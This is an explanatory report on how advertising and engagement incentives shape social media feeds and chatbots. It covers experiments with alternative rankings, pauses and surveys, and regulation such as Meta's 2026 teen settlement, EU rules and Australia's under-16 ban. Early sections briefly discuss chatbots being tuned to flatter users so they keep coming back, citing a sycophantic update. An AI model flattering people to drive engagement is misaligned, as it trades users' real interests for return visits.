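Suppose a subscriber brings in $10 a month after running costs, and the company values each dollar of next month's income at 95 cents today. A permanent subscriber is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = $200. If one ad-free answer raises the chance that a user will subscribe by 0.02 percentage points, that answer is worth 0.02% of $200, or 4 cents. The company would earn more by showing a 10-cent ad for flights, but not by showing a 1-cent ad beside a question about French verbs.

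Competition raises the cutoff, because annoyed users can easily switch to a rival. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which showing many ads raised revenue at first but drove users away, and removing the ads later didn't fully repair the damage.

The model doesn't include age, but a 13-year-old with no money of her own is unlikely to subscribe soon, so an ad-free answer to her is worth less to the company. Without a rule against it, a company following the cutoff would show her more ads than an adult who might pay.

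It also assumes that people return because they have had good experiences with ad-free answers. A flattering answer would count as a good experience if it brought someone back. Competition may therefore push companies to remove ads and, as in OpenAI's "Code Orange", to make their chatbots more appealing in ways that aren't always good for users.

### Reasons to keep conversations short

The best argument that chatbots will turn out differently from feeds is that people pay for chatbots to help them get things done. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. If ChatGPT helps people, the argument goes, they will subscribe. But OpenAI also treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. Zuckerberg made a similar assumption about Instagram, and the sycophantic update also did well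 on return visits.

The argument is stronger where customers can check the work. A company that pays for a coding assistant will soon notice if it praises broken code, whereas a lonely person paying for a companion has no such test. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products pay by usage, so OpenAI earns more when they use more, but they see the bill and can look for a cheaper way to do the job.

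Long conversations also cost the company money. Showing someone another minute of an existing video costs a platform very little, while a chatbot has to compute every reply. If each reply costs one cent, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and gets 40 replies an hour costs the company $12 a month if she chats for an hour a day, and $36 if she chats for three. If computing gets much cheaper, the company will have less reason to keep her conversations short.

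Chatbots could also provide some of the teaching that the market for children's apps does not. In the earlier example, nobody built the reading tutor because it would have cost $10 million and earned little from ads. A general chatbot can explain fractions to a child using a model that other customers have already paid for, so a tutor no longer has to earn back its full development cost.

Whether a chatbot teaches well depends on what its developer rewards. A pupil who wants to finish her homework may rate a chatbot that gives her the answer higher than one that asks her to try again. Her teacher, judging by how she does in a test a month later, might prefer the one that made her try again.

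## Can feeds be designed for something other than engagement?

A feed's ranking formula adds up predictions, which can be about things other than clicks. In the earlier example, a quarrel about a school closing scored 0.95 and a parent's guide to the remaining schools scored 0.60, because people were more likely to reply to the quarrel. Designers have proposed scoring posts on other things, having other people write the formula, or keeping the formula and removing features such as endless scrolling.

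### Asking users, and seeing whether they come back

Researchers at Meta have published an unusually full account of a ranking that uses survey answers. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe asking people, straight after a video, how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. A model then predicts the probability *p* that a given user would say "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. The prediction changes the video's score in two cases:

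- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus, α.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − *p*).

Suppose the model gives the guide 0.80 and the quarrel 0.30, and the company sets α at 0.2 and β at 0.5. The guide's ranking score rises to 0.80 and the quarrel's falls to 0.91, so the quarrel still ranks first. A bonus of 0.4 would put the guide ahead.

In a 14-day test on a large social platform, the new ranking cut reports of objectionable content by about 1.4% without reducing visits per user, which rose by 0.03%.

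But the survey asked about coming back, which is itself a form of engagement. Someone might expect to return to the school quarrel every evening and still think it a waste of time. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked "Was this video worth your time?" When the model used those answers, its accuracy in predicting who would return the next day stayed at 78%, compared with 83% when it used answers to the question about returning. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to choose the ones closest to engagement.

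A company can also judge changes by whether people are still using the service months later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the write-up of the workshop of platform experts mentioned earlier, gives two examples in which the long-term result was the opposite of the early one. When YouTube pushed down "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook removed some of its quality checks for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. Companies usually test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily have misjudged both changes.

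Another weakness of surveys is that people can be pleased by posts that mislead them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans read feeds of three posts on political and social topics. The feed of posts popular with the reader's own political side left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of any tested, but they rated it more insightful. Adding users' ratings to the score might therefore have favoured that feed.

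### Posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose people disagree about whether to close a school, and a platform is ranking two posts, a quarrel and a guide. Of those who want the school closed, 50% approve of the quarrel and 20% approve of the guide. Of those who want it open, 4% approve of the quarrel and 18% approve of the guide. If the groups are the same size, the quarrel has the higher average approval, 27% to 19%. But if the platform ranks each post by the *lower* of its two figures, the guide ranks first, 18% to 4%.

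Twitter, now X, adopted a version of this to decide which users' corrections to show beneath misleading posts. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an internal Facebook study which found that comments were of much higher quality when they drew responses from a politically diverse audience. The drawback is that a justified complaint will rank low if one side doesn't want to hear it.

A related design reduces the influence of the most extreme users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a test on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users got an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological one, or one that ranked very frequent posters lower. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked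 one, and they saw less toxic content.

It isn't clear how much of that came from making frequent posters less visible. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the researchers made no decisions about content, but Northwestern University says the feed also directly lowered the chance of showing toxic posts. Bluesky's users also lean left, so results might differ on other networks.

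### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

For the largest independent test of alternative rankings, Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. They recruited American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and had them install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The final sample of 9,386 people either kept the platforms' own rankings or got one of the five alternatives on all three sites. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

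| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar material | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which people took positions associated with the other party | Not significant |
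| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model judged appealing to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party.

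People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. There was no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People didn't learn more about the news either, even when the algorithm added news to their feeds.

They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced posts people might have valued with posts from unfamiliar accounts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers admit in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they never really tested the algorithms on users beforehand, and suggest that news about the other side may just be "kind of a downer". Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best of the five,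 since it reduced polarisation without measurably worsening people's experiences.

The result on polarisation is less secure than the others. The researchers examined ten main outcomes, and even if the algorithms had no effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the outcomes were independent). The results for time on X and for users' experiences passed a stricter test. But all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, and two earlier experiments found changes of 2.1 and 0.96 points on the same scale.

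Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and journalists and politicians had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people. Their prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

### Moving toxic posts or hiding them

Some of the same researchers helped build the extension used in the earlier experiment with 664 adults. It hid toxic posts from some participants, whose symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD compared with the rest. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues blame lost contact with friends and political allies. Consistent with this, the effect was 0.19 SD for Democrats and 0.16 SD for Republicans, but only 0.03 SD for independents. Among the hidden political posts whose side could be identified, most came from the user's own side. Symptoms were still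 worse after twelve weeks, so people don't seem to have got used to the change.

The researchers also suggest that people feel better about themselves when they see others behaving badly. Participants whose feeds the extension had cleaned up rated themselves less favourably compared with other people.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The researchers added the questions on loneliness only after the main survey of the first wave, so fewer people answered them. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled ended up in the analysis, though dropping out was unrelated to which version they got.

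The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on wellbeing, and its algorithms mostly moved toxic posts down or replaced political ones. It may matter whether a user can still find the argument by scrolling further. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a warning label on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or being more lenient with posts from friends than with those from influencers. Both ideas fit their explanation, but the researchers haven't tested either.

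### Letting users write the formula

Another approach is to ask users what they want before they see any posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a list of 19 basic values from psychology, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model judges how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user chooses the weights:

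score = Σ user's weight × how strongly the post expresses the value

A user who gave caring a large positive weight and dominance a negative one would probably see the guide above the quarrel. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell their value-ranked feed from X's usual one, though this got harder as they adjusted more values. The order of posts in the two feeds was almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. Being able to recognise the feed doesn't show that people were better off with it, and the experiments didn't follow them over time.

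People also find it hard to describe what they want. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not think to say how much sarcasm is too much. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had a language model interview people about what a feed was for and show them awkward cases. In a study with 400 participants, 48% of those interviewed preferred the resulting feed to one built from their own written description, and 29% preferred the one from their description. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that lets people attach examples to their requests for videos. Its users saw more of what they had asked for than users of a simpler tool and spent a larger share of their viewing time on it, but the tool didn't clearly reduce the videos they had asked to avoid.

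Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users adjust any ranking control beyond choosing whom to follow. Asking for a feed in ordinary language may be easier than using these controls. The Next Web (2026) describes Attie, an app that turns a request such as "electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network" into a working feed on Bluesky.

Bluesky is the main place where outsiders can offer feeds to the public. Popowski and colleagues say that people have made tens of thousands of them, some with tens of thousands of users. Because the feeds are separate from the network, a user who dislikes one can drop it and keep her friends. The collective trap that keeps students on TikTok would still keep her on the network, but she could choose a feed that doesn't use the company's ranking.

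Bluesky is small, though, reporting over 43 million users, just over 1% of the number who use Meta's apps every day. Third-party feeds can also bring back the incentive to keep readers scrolling. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes a marketplace where people who make Bluesky feeds can earn money by selling sponsored posts in them. But readers can leave one of these feeds more easily than they could leave Facebook.

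### Adding a pause

A platform can give people more chances to stop without changing its ranking. Turning off autoplay cut Netflix viewing by 21 minutes a day, as described earlier. Endless scrolling probably also keeps people on longer, since there is never a last post, but SocietyByte's *From Mindless to Mindful* (2026) notes that researchers have studied it surprisingly little.

The best evidence on pauses comes from teenagers. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 269 people aged 13 to 17 installed an app that interrupted them as they opened social media. After two weeks of ordinary use, one group had to wait six seconds each time. Another had to say how long they planned to stay, and got a reminder if they went over. A third had to answer questions about their reasons and feelings every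 fifth time they opened social media.

Over four weeks, the six-second wait cut daily use by 36% and the planning question cut it by 31%. Teenagers who had to wait opened the apps 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time, so the wait seems to have mainly reduced habitual checking. Use during school hours fell by about 40% in both groups. The planning question cut use more among teenagers who scored high on a measure of social media addiction (38%) than among those who scored low (23%).

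Every group got some kind of interruption, so there was no ordinary control group. But the teenagers who answered questions every fifth time barely changed their use, which makes it unlikely that the others would have cut down anyway. The teenagers were also about as satisfied with social media as before. Six seconds of waiting had a far larger effect on use than any of the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so it would also cost an advertising-funded company far more.

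### If better rankings cost so little, why don't platforms use them?

Platforms already use some of these changes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts, and YouTube continued to demote tabloid videos. Most of the changes that platforms adopt also help them keep users. Companies have less reason to adopt changes that mainly benefit other people, such as those that slightly reduce political hostility, which is also why nobody built the reading tutor.

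A small drop in the time people spend on a platform can also mean a large loss of revenue. If participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used Facebook about as much as those in the earlier toxicity experiment, roughly 14 minutes a day on a computer, then a drop of 0.37 minutes was a fall of 2.6%. If Meta's advertising revenue fell by the same percentage, the company would lose about $5 billion a year. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the last ads of the day are worth less than average, but few managers would accept it in exchange for 0.027 SD less polarisation. They would also worry that users would spend the freed time on a competitor's platform.

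This can't explain the case of X, where the alternative rankings increased use. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers conclude that we can't assume platforms have already found the best combination of what is good for business and what is good for society. X may never have tried anything similar, or it may have done so and disliked that users reported slightly worse experiences.

Companies would have trouble measuring the benefits even if they wanted to. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking usually move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD. A simple experiment needs survey answers from about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. Facebook can survey that many people, but a start-up can't. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that companies often judge their staff by engagement and rarely run tests for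 as long as a year. An engineer whose bonus depends on this quarter's usage has little reason to defend a change like YouTube's through its bad first three weeks.

Legal pressure can push companies to change their feeds, but it can also discourage them from testing alternatives. Desmarais (2026), in *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm?*, reports that the European Commission found TikTok's "addictive design" in breach of EU law, which makes it riskier for a company to leave its feed as it is. But if a company tests a calmer feed, finds that it helps and then shelves it, the results could be used against the company in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

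The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a set of standards written by researchers and technologists, tries to remove some of these obstacles. It would have platforms publish the weights in their ranking formulas and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build them. Platforms would also have to withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let outsiders audit them. Users could choose between several rankings, at least one of which would have to serve their long-term interests.

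The weak point of designing feeds to serve users' interests is deciding what those interests are. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) proposes that outside surveys ask people what they regret, as a check on companies' claims. That seems sensible, because a company that writes its own questions can look for wording that gets the answer it wants. Workshop participants said, for example, that many users will call almost anything "worth your time".

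### Almost none of these tests included children

Nearly all research on alternative feeds, including the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the toxicity experiment, has studied adults. Nobody knows whether a bridging feed would benefit a 13-year-old, who may care much more about her classmates than about political parties. Hiding toxic posts could be worse for her than for adults if it hides what her friends are saying, or better if the posts insult her.

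Designs for children have had more success with narrow aims. Participants at the workshop said that platforms can reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but that raising general wellbeing is difficult. The judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to hide "like" counts by default for under-18s, but an internal Instagram study found that hiding them reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by only 2% and had no effect on wellbeing. The study doesn't seem to have been specifically about children.

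Whether a feature is on by default strongly affects how many people use it. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. In other documents, Meta found that young users rarely change their settings. A calmer feed will therefore reach very few teenagers if they have to find it in a menu.

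*Better Feeds* proposes that minors get a feed ranked for long-term value by default. A platform that didn't know enough about what benefits them would have to give them a non-personalised feed instead. This would give companies a reason to find out what benefits minors, but such a feed may not be safer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some adults a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20%, respectively. A child might spend less time on this kind of feed but see worse material, and no experiment has yet measured whether she would be better off.

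## What have regulators required, and has it worked?

By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers in most American states choose a chronological home feed on Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to this in August, along with limits on teenagers' time, notifications and filters, to end the states' lawsuit in Oakland. Elsewhere, governments have set a minimum age for social media, banned some advertising to children, or told companies to find and fix addictive features themselves.

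Rules like these can change a company's incentive to hold children's attention, or only limit the results. A company still has a reason to look for ways around a rule if another minute of a child's time is worth as much to it as before. Making that minute worth less weakens this reason, but the company may also produce less for children, as developers and video makers did when they lost targeted advertising.

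### Time and features

The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. According to the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must by default:

- limit under-18s to two hours a day
- block them from its apps between midnight and 6 a.m.
- send them no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
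- hide the number of likes on posts

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Meta must also stop under-18s from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Some of the terms become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent ones, as PPC Land (2026) explains:

| | At first | If all three rivals accept equivalent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
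| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these limits last | 5 years | Until the 10-year agreement ends |
| Meta's total payments | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.2 billion, if the richest rivals also pay |

Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more don't count towards the limit. Autoplay stays on unless teenagers or their parents turn it off. A Stanford researcher points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the settlement doesn't restrict endless scrolling.

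The two-hour limit gives Meta less reason to keep the heaviest users, who are probably the most at risk, on Instagram for longer. Meta gains little from a feature that would keep a teenager there for four hours instead of three. But each extra minute within the two hours earns Meta as much as before, so it still has just as much reason to get a teenager who uses Instagram for 40 minutes a day to stay for 60. The limit also gives Meta a new reason to offer teenagers long videos, which may be better for them than short clips or may just take up more of the evening.

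The night block has the best evidence behind it, because teenagers' accounts of harm are most consistent about sleep. However, midnight is late for a 13-year-old on a school night. The evidence for the other features is weaker. Meta must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, whereas the six-second wait that cut Danish teenagers' use by 36% came each time they opened an app. *‘You only get like two hours of alcohol’* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that very few teenagers used Instagram's existing "take a break" prompt when it was optional, and that they could swipe it away after Meta made it the default. The new pauses must become longer or more prominent as use continues, so they may work better.

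Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August 2026, the day the parties announced it, and it took effect the next day. The Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor their accounts, but declined to prolong the litigation "for a tweak". The feed option and the pauses are due in late December, and most of the other changes by late February 2027, so nobody can yet say whether they work.

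### How much does the settlement cost Meta?

The maximum of $17.2 billion comes to about $1.7 billion a year. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) puts the total at roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the decade, and *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) puts it at about three months' profit. Meta's figure of $18 billion seems to include a separate deal with Texas, which *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST) values at over $1 billion.

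Whether that is a lot depends on how much Meta earns from teenagers. If Zuckerberg was right that they bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue, the maximum payment would equal most of what Meta earns from them worldwide. If Raffoul and colleagues were right that American teenagers on Instagram alone brought in $4 billion in 2022, it would be less than half of that. Meta owes the same amount whether teenagers spend ten minutes or two hours a day on its apps, so the payment doesn't make their time any less profitable, though it may deter companies that fear similar lawsuits.

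### What critics say is missing

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer who testified in Oakland, called the settlement a "significant milestone" but told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that it "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. He thinks Meta needs to change what it recommends to teenagers, because a feed designed to leave them wanting more will still do so when they reach the limit. The comparison holds only if the feed is harmful from the first minute, which the research on wellbeing doesn't establish. But he is right that the settlement regulates how long teenagers see the feed much more than what is in it.

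Béjar also wants someone other than Meta to measure how much harm young people experience. Under the settlement, an independent auditor with access to Meta's data, staff and internal documents will review the company's compliance each year for five years. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public will get summaries of the findings, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that people are unlikely to see the data behind them.

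New Mexico did not join the settlement, having already won its own case. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that his state had secured a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages, both of which the settlement lacks. He still called the settlement "real progress". The gap in private messaging matters because messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. The exemption lets teenagers keep in touch with friends, but it also leaves a channel open to strangers.

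### Why the terms depend on rivals

Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. If a two-hour limit applies only to Instagram, and she spends 40 minutes of the freed hour on TikTok, she is online for only 20 minutes less and Meta has lost some of her time to TikTok. If both apps had a one-hour limit, she would spend two hours on them instead of four, and neither company would have taken time from the other.

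Harris warned of this problem in 2013, and Meta (2026) now makes the same argument, saying that when teenagers face restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another". The first experiment that hid toxic posts found some evidence of such switching among adults. Platformer calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms shows how this could happen.

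If Meta's rivals accept the limits, it will have to halve the time a teenager can spend on Instagram alone. If the richest of them also make matching payments, Meta will owe the states another $500 million a year. Yet it publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join. Either Meta expects to gain more from restrictions on its competitors than it would lose, or it expects them to refuse and sees the appeal as an easy way to look responsible.

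The arrangement also gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue the other companies. California's attorney general said the states would not be satisfied until they had dealt with the whole industry, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). A state or federal law that imposed equivalent limits would also count towards the condition. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra payments would ever fall due, because the other companies weren't parties to the case.

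A law covering every platform would be simpler than a contract that depends on companies that didn't sign it, but Congress has not passed one. Gioino reports that the Kids Online Safety Act left committee in March 2026 and then stalled again. A settlement negotiated with one large company may also favor that company over its smaller competitors, which would find age checks and audits harder to afford.

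### Rules about ranking

Meta must offer new teenage users the chronological feed within 10 days and remind them of it every 90 days, and it can't preselect either answer. This probably won't change what most of them see. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that the option was "a major missed opportunity", because few people change their settings and the requirement covers only the home feed. She would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people they want in their recommendations. Meta has the same incentive to hold attention under either feed, but the chronological one gives it fewer ways to do so.

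California and New York went further in 2024, passing laws that bar platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These are, roughly, feeds that choose posts using information about the user or the user's behaviour. New York's law could not take effect without detailed rules from the state's attorney general, who proposed them in September 2025. California's law also calls for platforms to start working out in January 2027 which of their users are minors.

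The main objection is that the government is telling companies how to arrange speech. In 2024, the US Supreme Court said that platforms are exercising free speech when they choose posts according to their own standards, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block California's rule on feeds as a whole, but it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that rule singled out particular content. Meta has now agreed in a settlement to hide like counts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the settlement as a framework that lawmakers had long wanted "but could not require".

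Supporters of such laws argue that a company expresses no opinion when it ranks posts with a formula trained on clicks, and a federal judge in California found in August 2026 that feeds selected for minors by algorithm are not protected speech. The supporters' argument seems stronger for a ranking based purely on predicted behaviour than for one that also demotes insults or promotes news. If courts accept it, a company could have more legal protection for a feed with editorial standards than for one without, which would be a fairly good incentive to adopt them. But the laws could still lead to feeds with worse material, as happened when Facebook and Instagram gave adults a chronological feed in 2020.

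The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors. Guidelines from July 2025 recommend that platforms turn off autoplay and similar features by default for children, and that they give more weight to what children say they want to see than to how they behave. The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission uses them to judge whether a company has complied with the law.

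On 10 July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had broken the law through addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. It had already reached a similar view of TikTok. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, that would be about $12 billion, or seven times the most it will pay American states in any year. A fine that large could make an addictive feature unprofitable even if it raised revenue from children. But preliminary findings carry no penalty, and Meta can argue that "addictive" is too vague a standard because Netflix and good novels are also hard to put down.

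The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive and manipulative design in consumer services more generally, including games. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, so any effects are years away.

### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, X and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. If the law worked perfectly, companies would earn nothing from under-16s, so they would have no incentive to hold these children's attention or to make anything better for them.

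Australia's ban has so far hardly reduced under-16s' use of social media. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study that questioned 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use was stable among those aged 12 and 13 and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. It rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover, so use by younger teenagers might also have risen without the law. But with so few participants, small differences between age groups could easily be due to chance.

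A larger survey by Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, reached a similar conclusion. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 4,000 people and is part of a two-year study. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) adds that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March as they had before the ban, and that their parents had become less aware of this use.

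These results cover only the first three months and don't show whether the law has affected wellbeing. Any average effect would probably be small. Suppose the law made 15% of under-16s give up social media, and giving it up improved their mental health by 0.1 SD, similar to the effect of quitting Facebook on adults. The average improvement among all under-16s would be only 0.015 SD, and a simple comparison would need about 70,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If evaluators find no effect on wellbeing, that will show that the ban hasn't helped children much in practice, but it will show very little about whether children are better off without social media.

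Many children got around the rule easily. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents in the Newcastle study had used a fake account, and up to 29% had used someone else's. About two-thirds had encountered some kind of age check, but usually one that asked for their age or a photo. eSafety blamed the companies for weak checks. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million, which Meta earns from advertising in about an hour and a half, so the companies may have had little financial reason to improve them.

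The government replied that minimum drinking ages are worth having even though some teenagers drink, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The analogy is reasonable in one respect, because a law can change what parents and children consider normal over several years. But a child who obeys a drinking age isn't usually cut off from her friends. The best argument for a minimum age for social media is that children stay on an app because other children do, and a ban lets them all leave together. If more than 85% of them are still there, a child who obeys loses her place in the group without the benefit of everyone leaving. A child who uses a fake adult account also loses the protections that platforms give to teenagers.

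Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have since advanced similar legislation without waiting for better evidence, according to Xinhua. Their laws could have larger effects if platforms enforce them more strictly. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restrictions on access. This would favour rules aimed at children who haven't joined social media yet, since they have no account or online friendships to lose.

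Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders away from children, including by adjusting their recommendations. These duties cover what a feed shows, so a company can comply and still try to maximise the time users spend on its service. The law may partly explain why fewer teenagers told the Youth Endowment Fund that they had seen violent content on social media, but a change between two surveys isn't enough to establish that.

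### The cost of checking ages

A platform can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, so it has to check adults' ages too. Under the settlement, Meta has a year to start checking the age of every user in the participating states. It may buy a method from another company or develop its own, such as one that estimates age from a face or from how someone uses the app.

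The settlement limits how often Meta can mistake teenagers for adults. For age-check methods it buys, the limit after a year is 3% of those aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. EFF (2026), an American digital-rights group, points out that the settlement doesn't limit how often Meta can mistake adults for teenagers. A company can catch more 17-year-olds by treating anyone who looks under 21 as a minor, but it will then misclassify many 19-year-olds. If the checks wrongly flagged 2% of 100 million adults, two million people would have to appeal or use a teenager's account. New users who refuse a check will also get most of a teenager's restrictions after two weeks, whatever age they give.

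EFF objects more broadly that the settlement makes Meta collect more information about its users when regulators should be making it collect less. Meta must delete data gathered only for age checks, but the settlement doesn't define the "reasonable" period it has for doing so, and Meta can keep some records about the checks for longer. Meta would prefer app stores to verify age once and pass the result on to every app. That would mean fewer checks, but would also move the cost and responsibility to Apple and Google.

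These objections conflict with the complaint about evasion. Australia's checks were easy to get around partly because many required so little from users. A check that few children could evade would probably require an official document or repeated scans, which more adults would refuse. Even then, as Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) notes, a determined teenager could find a way around the limits. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites, but social networks are a harder case because most of their content is legal for minors to see.

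Teenagers who can't rely on their parents may have the most to lose. A gay 15-year-old in a hostile family might find his only support in an online group, and an age limit could cut him off from it. Under the settlement he could keep using Instagram, but he would need a parent to relax the time limit. The parent could then see the usernames of his connections and of everyone who messages him. EFF also worries that state officials could use the settlement's content rules to press Meta to hide information about sexuality or abortion from teenagers.

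Exempting messages would only partly help, because he could still talk at any hour to people he already knew, but the exemption wouldn't help him find them. Regulators could let a school counsellor or doctor approve changes in place of a parent, or restrict features such as autoplay without restricting access. Restricting features would protect teenagers whether or not they had helpful parents, and wouldn't require much information about their friends.

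### Data and advertising

Limits on advertising come closest to addressing companies' financial incentive to keep children online. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiles of their personal data. If the ban cut the price of ads shown to minors by 40%, a feature that keeps them online longer would earn the company 40% less. The company would still have a reason to build the feature, especially if it also works on adults.

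The Meta settlement does little of this. The settlement bars Meta from using data from under-13s for advertising, but children that young aren't supposed to be on its apps. None of the terms that California's attorney general listed limits how Meta advertises to teenagers. For anyone who blames the business model, this may be the settlement's largest omission, because Meta can still earn advertising revenue from whatever use by teenagers the settlement allows.

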